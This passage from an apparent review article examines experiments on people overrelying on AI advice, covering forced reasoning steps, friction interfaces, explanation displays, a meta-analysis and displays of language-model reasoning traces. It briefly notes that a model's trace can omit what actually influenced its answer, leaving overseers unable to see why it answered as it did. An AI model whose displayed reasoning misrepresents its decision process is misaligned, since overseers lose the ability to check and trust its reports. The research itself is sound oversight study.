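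Participants also answered questions about their *need for cognition*, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among the higher-scoring half, the forcing designs reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%. Among the lower-scoring half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the steps mostly benefit people who already like to think. However, they tested each half separately instead of comparing the gains, which makes this conclusion less certain. Both halves also improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (21 and 17 points). Their attitudes differed more clearly. High scorers liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while low scorers rated them about the same.

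### Questions after the advice

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps on the plan that an AI writing assistant proposes before it produces a draft. Their 214 online participants worked through five tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. In three of the tasks, the plan had a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps, and the flaw carried over into the draft. Participants read the plan and the draft, rated how ready both were to use, completed their group's reasoning step, rated both again and wrote feedback.

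One group picked a step in the plan and identified the assumption behind it. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group clicked "Proceed".

Overreliance was significantly lower with the assumptions question, where it was lowest, than with the what-if question, where it was highest. Neither question differed reliably from clicking "Proceed". This is some evidence for preferring the assumptions question to the what-if question, but little evidence that either is better than no question. Reported workload did not differ significantly among the four groups. Participants rated the two questions combined as the most helpful, although the combination did not measurably reduce overreliance.

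Even the ranking of the two questions is in some doubt, because the two published analyses conflict. The assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the raw figures, but when Ghosh and colleagues ran a regression that adjusted for differences between tasks and people, the group's odds of accurate feedback were less than half the control group's (an odds ratio of 0.45). In the same regression, people did better on the flawed tasks, whereas in the raw figures they did worse. Both reversals would appear if the regression had mistakenly counted inaccurate feedback as accurate. In that case, the assumptions question would come out better than no question.

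### When the step is taken away

Employers are unlikely to require a reasoning step on every case indefinitely, so it matters how people handle cases without one. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 employees of a large company to each write replies to eight questions about matters such as maternity leave and travel policy. Each question came with a reference document and a reply suggested by a language model. Half of the suggestions were hallucinations, plausible statements that the document did not support.

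Each employee got one type of aid on four of the eight tasks. Some had to write their own reply before seeing the AI's, some had to read the document first, and some saw highlighting on the passages most similar to the AI's reply. None of the aids significantly reduced the harm from hallucinations. There was little overreliance to reduce, since employees used text from only 13% of the hallucinated suggestions, compared with 92% of the accurate ones.

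On tasks without an aid, employees from the write-first group used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% for the highlighting group. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people found writing their own reply tiresome and compensated by relying on the AI more when they no longer had to. If so, an experiment that measures only the cases with the step will overstate its benefit, because it will miss the added reliance on the AI in the other cases.

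The write-first group's average of 61% is also worrying because it means the group used at least 23% of the hallucinated suggestions on these tasks, well above the 13% for the study as a whole. Half of the suggestions were wrong, so someone who used every accurate suggestion and no hallucinated one would score 50%.

The evidence for compensation is still weak. The effect of having an aid on a task clearly varied with the type of aid (*p* = 0.008), but the direct comparison of 61% with 42% was between two small groups of different people and was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). Because the tasks came in random order, some employees did tasks without the step before they had done any with it, so they had nothing to compensate for yet. The 61% may also have been these employees' normal level, with writing first reducing their use of the AI on tasks that included that step because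 they already had a reply. A group that never had any aid would help to settle this, but the experiment did not include one.

Ashktorab and colleagues also found that some people who had written a correct reply before seeing the AI's then added the AI's incorrect reply to their own. In a task about hotel bookings, the AI wrongly said that employees could use the corporate credit card for personal travel. One submitted reply repeated this and then explained, correctly, that personal bookings go on a personal card. Yes-or-no decisions do not have this problem, because a clinician who has recorded "no bleed" must choose between that and the tool's "bleed".

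### Thinking or only time

All of these steps take time, so any benefit might come from the pause alone. In the meal experiment, a 30-second wait did not differ significantly from deciding first or asking for the advice, which is consistent with a pause being enough. But only about 44 people used each design, and each person saw three wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

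Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to separate the two. They had 398 online participants write a short essay on the four-day working week from four source summaries. Participants then judged, without AI help, eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Half the passages misreported the evidence or drew conclusions it did not support.

One group wrote the essay without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot. In the engage-to-unlock group, the chatbot only guided the writer until software found a position and a supporting argument in the draft, and then it offered to write text. The time-matched group had the same chatbot, but each member's was set to unlock at the time it had unlocked for someone in the engage-to-unlock group. Of the 60 people in the time-matched group whose chatbot unlocked before they submitted, 38 had not yet written a position and a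 supporting argument, and 16 of those still had an empty page.

| Average minutes | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Time-matched | Engage-to-unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the essay | 22.6 | 23.3 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Judging the passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 17.4 |

The engage-to-unlock group judged the passages almost three minutes faster than the time-matched group and almost five minutes faster than the chatbot group. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences. The engage-to-unlock group found and correctly classified 44% of the flaws, and the time-matched group 45%. Thinking first may therefore have made later checking quicker, but it did not help participants catch more errors than a delay did.

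Su and colleagues suggest that the early work on the essay gave people a better basis for judging the passages. The result for the group without AI is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because its members did all their own thinking and still took 21 minutes. The comparison with the time-matched group is also imperfect, because Su and colleagues recruited that group separately and a software fault kept 14 of its 94 members from receiving their unlock.

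Participants in the engage-to-unlock group reported more effort than those using the ordinary chatbot (5.15 versus 4.47 on a seven-point scale), but they were not significantly more frustrated. Their effort rating did not differ significantly from that of the time-matched group, so the delay and the more restricted chatbot may account for most of the added effort.

Reasoning before seeing the AI's advice may even be harmful for overseers in a hurry, such as a clinician with a long queue of scans. Su and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model supported critical thinking when people were short of time, but could impair it when they had enough.

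### Effort spent on the task or on the interface

Cognitive load theory predicts that extra effort helps only if it goes into the task. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six interfaces that deliberately made a chatbot harder to use. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight short answers, one with each of these interfaces, one with a plain chatbot and one with no chatbot. The table shows the average change from the plain chatbot in NASA-TLX workload, NASA-TLX frustration and participants' later recall of their own text, scored from 0 to 1. Recall averaged 0.38 with the plain chatbot.

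| Interface | What the person had to do | Workload | Frustration | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | +5.73 | +7.58 | +0.23 |
| Timer Lockout | Move a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds at a time | +5.65 | +7.54 | +0.29 |
| Elenchus | Work from questions, because the chatbot gave no answers | +5.59 | +6.54 | +0.40 |
| Less is More | Make do with one sentence per reply | +4.56 | +5.83 | +0.21 |
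| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys at once to see the reply | +4.55 | +5.74 | +0.23 |
| No chatbot | Write unaided | +3.44 | +1.71 | +0.50 |
| User Echo | Draft a tentative answer before seeing the reply | +2.13 | +2.29 | +0.07 |

Five of the six interfaces raised workload more than removing the chatbot did, so an overseer with such a tool might reasonably prefer to work without it.

Elenchus and Timer Lockout raised workload by almost the same amount, but only Elenchus added work that resembles checking, because it made people answer questions. One participant said that these questions were "giving directions on what you can think about". With Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal, where text disappeared, the same person was preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info".

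Of the six interfaces, User Echo is the closest to having people decide before they see the AI's advice. It added the least workload but was also the only one that did not significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that people who had contributed an idea could still adopt the chatbot's finished prose without engaging with it. They measured what people remembered and whether they felt the text was theirs, so it remains unknown which of these interfaces would help people catch errors.

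Some participants found ways around the steps within a session of about an hour, although they knew that researchers were recording them. One reached the 20-word minimum by adding long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts. The cost-benefit account predicts token answers like these.

### Using the steps selectively

If reasoning steps are tiring and make people reject good advice, one remedy is to use them less often. Two groups suggested ways to do this but did not test them. Buçinca and colleagues propose adding a step only where a model predicts, from the AI's uncertainty and the user's motivation to think, that it will substantially improve the decision. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend adding one when the AI's confidence is low.

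Suppose the CT tool is wrong on 10 of 100 scans, and a clinician catches 3 of these errors with no added step and 5 with a step on every scan. If the step appears only on the 20 scans where the tool is least confident, and these include 6 of the errors, the clinician should catch 4.2 on average. That is 60% of the improvement from using the step on every scan, with a fifth of the interruptions. This assumes that the clinician checks the other 80 scans as carefully as before. If the clinician treats the absence of a step as a sign that the advice is safe, and misses all 4 of the remaining errors, the total drops to 3, the same as with no step at all. The pattern that Ashktorab and colleagues found on tasks without an aid, if real, makes this a serious possibility.

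Designers could also choose whom to interrupt. Ghosh and colleagues cite research by Swaroop and colleagues that identified a class of "over-reliers", who put in less effort and feel less agency when they use AI decision support. Identifying such people at work requires a fairly long record of how they responded to wrong advice. Someone who follows wrong advice half the time has a one in eight chance of following it three times in a row, so three cases would not reliably distinguish this person from someone who always follows it. In many workplaces, errors are discovered late or never, so the organisation would have to plant test cases.

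The people whom friction is meant to help may also resist it. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) watched six designers use an AI to brainstorm products for students. After an ordinary round, the tool added friction. It first hid every second word of its output, then showed the output one word at a time, and finally gave its ideas only as cryptic metaphors. One designer, who had copied the AI's output verbatim in the ordinary round, rejected every kind of friction: "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on." Another enjoyed the metaphors as a "mini-game". Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it.

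They also describe *friction fatigue*, in which people become less willing to tolerate the extra effort as it accumulates. In their example, a designer coped with the hidden words and the delay but gave up on the metaphors. The metaphors always came last, so it is unclear whether the earlier rounds had worn this person out or the metaphors were simply harder. The task was also brainstorming, which has no wrong answers to catch, and six participants are too few to establish a general pattern.

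The meal experiment only partly supports the conclusion. With the ordinary designs, people with a high need for cognition followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient more often than low scorers did (77% against 50%), partly because low scorers made more mistakes of their own. The high scorers, who overrelied most, also liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, but they were people who enjoy thinking, not people looking for a shortcut. Low scorers did not seem to mind the forcing designs, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter steps might suit them.

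Participants in that experiment could not turn the steps off. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend letting users opt out, because people abandon tools when they cannot avoid the friction. However, the designer who copied everything verbatim would probably have opted out first.

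## Experiments on explanation displays

Explanation displays show the reasons for a recommendation beside it, without interrupting the user. Because clinicians can ignore them, a hospital can add them without meeting the resistance that forced steps provoke. But a display helps people catch errors only if they read it, and it saves effort only if it replaces work they would otherwise have done. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly with predictive models, which sort cases into categories or estimate a number.

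### What the displays show

Suppose the CT tool also uses the patient's record, and puts the probability of a bleed at 80%. The common displays might look like this:

| Display | What the clinician sees | What the clinician still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Bright patch +60 points, blood thinners +15, age under 40 −5 | Whether the patch is blood |
| Highlighted region | An outline around the patch | Whether the patch is blood, and whether there is another one elsewhere |
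| Similar examples | The three most similar earlier scans, with their diagnoses | Whether they are similar in ways that matter |
| Rule | If there is a bright patch and the patient takes blood thinners, then bleed | Whether this patient is an exception |
| Counterfactual | With a patch half as bright, the result would be "no bleed" | Whether that difference matters medically |
| Confidence score | 80% | Why the tool might be wrong |

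Many tools compute feature weights with a method called SHAP, which divides up the gap between the model's average output and its output for this patient. If the average is 10%, the weights in the table account for the rest:

$$10 + 60 + 15 - 5 = 80$$

A feature's weight is its average effect on the output when a program adds the features one at a time, in every possible order. The sum of the weights is exact, but it describes the model's behaviour, which may be wrong. If the model has mistaken a calcium deposit for blood, the deposit still gets its weight of +60.

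Rules have a similar limitation. They often come with a precision figure, the share of cases matching the rule in which the model gives the same answer. A rule with 95% precision therefore predicts the model's answers well, whether or not those answers are correct.

### When the display supplies much of the answer

Before 2023, researchers had rarely measured how explanations affect mental load. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, found only five experiments that had done so, most of which tested a single display. Herm then compared five displays in an online experiment that recruited 271 prospective physicians and used the answers of 246. Each participant judged six chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, one without an explanation and one with each display, and rated the effort of each judgement from 1 to 7.

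| Display | Median effort | Correct | Average seconds | Mental efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6 | 49% | 73 | −0.34 |
| Overview of how the model works | 5 | 55% | 52 | −0.15 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 65% | 50 | −0.11 |
| Similar examples | 4 | 68% | 60 | −0.08 |
| Why not the other diagnosis | 3 | 81% | 39 | 0.23 |
| Region relevant to the diagnosis | 2 | 87% | 35 | 0.34 |

The last column adapts a measure from research on teaching materials. In its original form, mental efficiency compares how well people did with how hard they worked:

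$$E = \frac{z_{\text{performance}} - z_{\text{effort}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each *z* is how many standard deviations a score lies above the experiment's average. A display with performance one standard deviation above average and average effort scores 0.71. Herm also includes response time in the formula. A score of zero is the average of the conditions in one experiment, so efficiency scores from different experiments are not comparable.

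The measure has a more serious problem for oversight, because people can score well by copying the AI. Clinician A, who accepted every recommendation and was right on 90 scans out of 100, would look extremely efficient. The students who read the X-rays may also have improved by copying the model's answer from the display, which helps only as long as the model is right. Without an explanation they did no better than a coin toss, while the model was right on 96% of its validation images. Herm suspected overreliance on the simplest displays and left it to later research to test whether people would notice wrong advice.

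Herm also reports a strong negative correlation between effort and performance (−0.86). The correlation appears to be calculated across the seven levels of the effort scale rather than across individual people, and the answers that students rated least effortful were not the most accurate.

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, studied Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good machine settings by learning from those already tried. They had 213 people adjust an imaginary egg-cooking machine with six settings, such as the egg's mass and the altitude. Each person had up to five attempts at each of six eggs. For the first three eggs, they saw only the AI's recommended settings. For the other three, they also saw a bar chart, a list of rules or a few sentences about which settings to change.

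People cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly without an explanation and 54% with one. With an explanation, mental demand on the NASA-TLX also fell from 64.8 to 58.6, and effort from 64.3 to 57.7. Mental demand fell with every explanation format, and the formats did not differ significantly in success or number of attempts.

Practice may account for some of this, because the eggs without explanations always came first. The explanations also contained better information than the recommendations. For an ostrich egg, the AI recommended a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8, but the explanation included advice to try values between 0.6 and 0.7, a range that contained the correct answer. An ordinary explanation would have given reasons for the incorrect 0.8.

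Overall workload did not change significantly, which is odd because mental demand, effort and frustration each fell by 6 to 8 points. The scoring of the performance scale may explain this. On the standard NASA-TLX, a high score on that scale means poor performance, but Chakraborty and colleagues treat the rise from 37.4 to 54.4 as an improvement. If they averaged the six scales without reversing that one, the rise would have offset most of the reductions on the other scales, leaving overall workload about half a point lower. With the scale reversed, overall workload would have fallen by about 6 points.

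### When people can already do the task

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested AI displays on 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, who classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified ten images without the AI, then ten more at each of four stages, with each stage showing more detail than the last. The first stage showed only the AI's diagnosis. The second added a probability for each diagnosis, the third the suspected tumour's location, and the fourth areas of high and low confidence around it.

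The extra detail did not significantly change mental demand, which stayed within 0.2 points of the first stage on a five-point scale. Stress rose by 0.39 points when the location appeared (*p* = 0.015), and by a non-significant 0.21 at the stages before and after. Only one of the six comparisons was significant, so the evidence that showing the location causes stress is weak. All participants went through the stages in the same order, so practice could have hidden an increase in mental demand.

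The probabilities had clearer effects. When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer. When it was 90% or more, their accuracy was lower than in the stage without probabilities, which Rezaeian and colleagues attribute to overreliance. According to the abstract, high confidence substantially increased trust, but the increase was not significant. The size of the fall in accuracy is unclear. The results list a significant fall of 1.5 percentage points for high confidence and a non-significant fall of 8.7 points for low confidence, which suggests that the two figures were swapped.

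In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) found an even stronger link between confidence and reliance. Their 288 online participants completed eight practice cases with feedback, then accepted or rejected eight loan applications. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's prediction, confidence and general accuracy, and others also saw feature weights, similar applicants, a rule or counterfactuals. After each case, they rated its difficulty from 1 to 7.

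The odds of people agreeing with the AI were 3.4 times as high on high-confidence cases as on low-confidence ones, and people rated the high-confidence decisions 0.41 points easier. But the AI was right on only two of the four high-confidence cases, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones, so people found the decisions easier where the AI was more often wrong. The confidence score may not have caused all of the difference in agreement and ease, because applications that receive a high score may also look more clear-cut to people.

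The scores were also easy to misread as the probability that a prediction was correct. Cau and Spano had calculated them from a measure of the model's uncertainty, and some were as low as 9%. They could not be probabilities of being correct, because the more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 50%.

None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly at the strict threshold set in advance (*p* < 0.01). Counterfactuals came closest (*p* = 0.015), followed by feature weights (*p* = 0.035). In further analyses, people found counterfactuals harder to understand, but relied on the AI more and found the task easier when counterfactuals appeared beside correct predictions.

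### Explanations that confirm a first choice

In all these experiments, a display could affect only the people who looked at it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found by accident that some people hardly look at explanations. They analysed data from 283 online participants, who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants decided first, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 73% of the time, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while the others saw the same feature weights as coloured highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

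To catch inattentive participants, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. Across the experiment, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 45% of cases. But they were not careless about the task, as their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the suggestion, although always following the AI would have worked about as well.

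The hidden instruction appeared only when the AI agreed with the person's first choice, and many people missed it. Looking for the reason, Spillner and colleagues found that people took about half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. The difference was about the same for people who had no explanation to read, so part of it arises because confirming an answer is quicker. Reading less is still the most likely reason people missed the instruction, but nobody knows how many would have noticed it after a disagreement.

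The danger for an overseer is making the same mistake as the AI. In the example of clinician B, four of the CT tool's ten errors matched B's own. A good explanation might have exposed those four, but B would have had little reason to read it because B already agreed with the tool. When people decide before seeing the AI's answer, they notice disagreements more easily, but they may also find agreement too reassuring.

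### Why the load results conflict

The effect of a display depends largely on what work it replaces. A display could take over work for medical students who could not read the X-rays and for people searching six egg settings by trial and error. The clinicians with the ultrasound images still had to read each image, and they also had to reconcile the displayed probability or location with their own opinion. The display could save them effort only if they trusted it enough to look less closely elsewhere.

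The difficulty of the case matters for the same reason. On an easy case, reading the explanation is extra work because a person can see the answer before finishing it, but even a fairly demanding explanation may be less work than solving a hard case from scratch.

There is less evidence on the role of expertise. Herm expected richer displays, such as similar examples, to become less overwhelming once users had training. The expertise reversal effect suggests that such displays could instead become a burden as users gain expertise. In the breast-cancer experiment, older clinicians reported less mental demand and stress than younger ones, but 28 people are too few to separate the effects of experience and age. None of these experiments compared students with specialists on the same display.

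It also matters whether people had to use the explanation. Herm told the students to base each classification on it, and the egg machine's "Cook" button did not work until people had changed a setting. In the student-dropout experiment, people could skip the explanation. Even so, text explanations quadrupled the time people spent on their final decision, bar charts tripled it and highlighting almost doubled it. Spillner and colleagues did not ask about workload. If they had, people who skipped the text would have reported little, and a tiring display could have looked harmless. At work, load scores might fall over time because people had learned to read the display or because they had stopped using it. The loan experiment took 18 minutes on average and the egg experiment about 25, which is too short to show either change.

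### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues used maze experiments to test whether explanations reduce overreliance when they make the AI's answers easier to check, as the cost-benefit account predicts. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a line tracing the AI's route. The line ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong, so they could check the answer by following it.

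| Change | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Adding the line to a 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 maze | No clear difference |
| Adding the line to a 50 × 50 maze | Lower |
| Describing the route in words instead of drawing it | Higher than with the line, and similar to no explanation |
| Colouring the route blue after it crosses a wall | Lower than with the plain line, at 0% |
| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | Lower |

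Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the line to help in the medium mazes too, and concluded that these may not have been hard enough. The most informative comparison is with the written description, which gave the same route as the line. Following "left, up, right" through a large maze took so much effort that people overrelied about as much as they did with no explanation. In a final experiment, 76 people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

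The blue line shows how far overreliance can fall, although only 15 people used it and each saw only three wrong answers. It worked because a line that crosses a wall proves that the route is wrong. Few real explanations contain such proof. An outline on a CT scan shows the clinician where to look, which makes that spot easier to check, but the clinician must still decide whether the patch is blood. The outline also does not reveal a bleed that the tool has missed.

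These results changed the question from whether explanations help to whether they make the AI's answers easier to check. Earlier experiments had often found no benefit, and Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort to check as the task itself. Reading an AI's argument about a passage, for example, is hardly quicker than reading the passage. In the maze experiments, people saw 30 of the smaller mazes or 15 of the large ones, too few to show whether they would eventually stop following the line to check the AI's answer.

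### Explanations that persuade

Explanations can persuade people even when the AI's answer is hard to check. In the student-dropout experiment, people who disagreed with the AI changed their answer 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Compared with no explanation, bar charts raised the odds of a change about fivefold and text more than sixfold, while highlighting had no significant effect. All three contained the same information, so the format seems to have made the AI more convincing.

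Text explanations sometimes persuaded people even when the AI was wrong. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text explanations gave in to the AI 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. Among those with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences statistically, and their estimate for text explanations is imprecise, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

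*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests how an explanation could both help and mislead. In the experiment, 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, either with or without feature weights to explain its advice. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and greater perceived transparency was associated with fewer changes from a right answer to a wrong one. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more of these harmful changes. The experiment found no comparable effects on changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

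This experiment randomised only whether explanations were present, so its other findings are correlational. People who trust AI for other reasons might both call it transparent and follow it. If the two paths are real, their effects could diverge with use, because a person who stops reading explanations loses the help in spotting errors but may still assume that a system which explains itself must be competent.

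### Whether the display suits people who enjoy thinking

There is only weak evidence that explanations work better for people with a high need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking that seemed to matter with forced steps. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the trait would change the effect of explanations in the hardest mazes, but it did not. In an unplanned analysis of the medium mazes, explanations made less difference to people who scored higher on the trait, perhaps because they checked anyway.

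Cau and Spano split their participants into 143 low scorers and 145 high scorers. Among those who saw explanations, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the loan decisions, and an analysis using exact scores gave the same result. Both groups ranked the application as most important, the explanation second and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last, although Cau and Spano had expected low scorers to prefer the AI's prediction and confidence to its explanation. The AI's confidence was still closely linked to participants' decisions.

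Cau and Spano suggest that the trait matters mainly when people must do something to get the explanation. They cite two studies of music recommendations by Millecamp and colleagues. In the 2019 study, users had to open the explanations, which made low scorers more confident in their playlists and high scorers less confident. In the 2020 study, the explanations were always visible and the trait had no effect on how people perceived them. In a 2022 nutrition experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, however, high scorers learned more from explanations that appeared automatically, although these came without a recommendation. These findings give an employer little basis for assigning displays by personality.

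### The 2026 meta-analysis

Experiments differ so much in task and display that averaging their results is informative. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies (from 27 articles) in which people chose between categories. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) covered only nine articles and found no significant benefit of explanations over AI advice alone.

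Haag measured each effect as the difference in average accuracy between two groups, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

| Explained AI compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Chance that a random person with explained AI does better |
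|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64% |
| AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 53% |

The last column is a conversion that assumes normally distributed scores, with 50% meaning no difference. Most of the benefit of explained AI seems to come from the advice, and very little from the explanation. An experiment that compares explained AI only with unaided people therefore provides almost no evidence about the effect of the explanation display.

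Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear randomisation, participants excluded after the fact and selective reporting. Compared with AI advice alone, the average effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk, so the pattern could partly reflect what those four happened to test. It also did not appear in the comparison with no support, where the studies with the lowest risk had larger effects.

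The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature weights and highlighted regions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for the group containing counterfactuals and rules. These results are hard to reconcile with Herm's X-ray experiment, where accuracy ranged from 55% to 87% depending on the display. Haag left out experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support, as Herm's students did, because practice with one can carry over to the next. Haag argues that a display helps when it fits the task, so a type that works for X-rays may not help with loans. An average over many tasks would hide such differences, which can be large even within one type, as the contrast between a drawn and a written maze route shows.

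Haag's outcome was overall accuracy, which can hide changes in error detection, as it did with clinicians A and B. A display that led people to catch more AI errors but also reject more correct advice could appear to have no effect, although a hospital worried mainly about missed errors might still want it. A display that persuaded people to follow the AI more often could raise accuracy, because the AI is usually right, while making its errors harder to catch.

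## Experiments that show people a language model's reasoning

Unlike the predictive models in most of the experiments on explanation displays, a language model can show the text it wrote while working towards its answer, called a *chain of thought* or *reasoning trace*. Developers train models to write this text because it makes the answers more accurate, and many products show all of it or a summary.

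A clinician can take in three feature weights at a glance, but has to read a reasoning trace roughly in order, because later steps build on earlier ones. A trace can also be very long relative to the question it answers. *ReTrace* (2025) includes a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 works out how many years passed between the end of a truce in 1410 and a peace treaty in 1422. In that trace, 88% of the steps checked or refined earlier work.

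A trace is also fluent prose, and text was the most persuasive format in the student-dropout experiment. Yet a trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. SHAP weights at least add up to the model's output, but a trace can omit something that influenced the answer (Conklin and North, *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). An overseer may therefore check every step, find no mistake and still not know why the model answered as it did. Some providers also withhold the full trace. According to Conklin and North, OpenAI's interface returns only summaries of the model's reasoning, while the interfaces for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash return the reasoning itself.

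### The 2025 hiring experiment

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps people judge when to overrule it. Their 752 online participants played hiring managers. A formula generated the correct decisions from three scores between 1 and 5, for education, experience and personality fit. Participants studied ten past decisions, then judged 20 candidates using only the education and experience scores and 20 more using all three. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never received the personality score, and Chen and colleagues told participants this before the second half.

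For each candidate, participants decided, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision but got no feedback. One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. Another saw a brief passage of reasoning, and a third saw an extensive passage that reached the recommendation in three different ways.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
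|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, both having the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant also knowing personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from knowing personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Showing the reasoning raised agreement in both halves, although the increase for the brief version in the first half narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.053). The brief and extensive versions had about the same effect. The added step of having everyone decide first did not protect them from being persuaded.

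In the first half, agreeing more often was sensible because the AI was more accurate than people who had the same information. In the second half, people had the advantage because the AI lacked the personality-fit score. Raising that score from 1 to 5 adds 6 points to a candidate's total in the formula, compared with 4.8 for experience and 4 for education, so an AI without it will reject some candidates whose personality fit should get them the job. A human overseer can correct those rejections, but not by following the AI. The 4.4-percentage-point increase in agreement means that each person agreed with the AI on almost one more candidate out of the 20 they judged.

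It is less certain that the extensive reasoning reduced accuracy. People who saw it gained 3.2 points less from knowing personality fit than people who saw no reasoning. But Chen and colleagues measured each group's gain against its accuracy in the first half, which the reasoning had slightly improved. Some of the difference may therefore come from that higher starting accuracy rather than from worse decisions later.

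Chen and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the original reasoning before showing it to people. They asked for three reasons supporting the final decision in the extensive version, and ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide" in the brief one. This removed the doubts and abandoned lines of reasoning that might have made people more cautious. Commercial products often shorten reasoning too, so the result probably applies better to them than to full traces.

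Both versions of the reasoning were short. In the published example, the extensive one was about 175 words and the brief one about 60, so their similar effects are little evidence of how people respond to traces that run to thousands of words. The text appeared at 20 words a second, several times faster than most people read, so participants may have reacted partly to the mere presence of reasoning. Chen and colleagues reported no measure of workload.

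### Traces with sections and highlights

Dividing a full trace into parts can make it less tiring to read. In *ReTrace*, a second language model sorts the steps into phases, such as defining the problem and verifying the answer, and summarises each phase. Readers click on a summary to open the text beneath it. Eighteen people each studied three traces, one as plain text, one as a timeline and one as blocks that fill the screen.

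Median workload on the NASA-TLX was 20.5 with plain text, 15 with the timeline and 12.5 with the blocks. The difference between plain text and blocks was significant, and one participant called the plain text "a book without chapters". People did not finish significantly faster with either new display than with plain text.

Most of the questions were about how the model had worked, such as how much of the trace it had spent on verification, which the new displays showed directly. Of the 18 people, 17 correctly judged whether the model's answer was right when using plain text, 17 when using the blocks and 16 when using the timeline. The problems were too easy to show whether the displays help people catch errors. People who read only the summaries could also miss a mistake that the second model had obscured.

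*HoT* (2025) directly tested how well people detect errors in a model's answers. In a "highlighted chain of thought", the model marks key facts in the question and the places in its answer that use them. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same text without them.

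| | Plain text | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72% | 55% |

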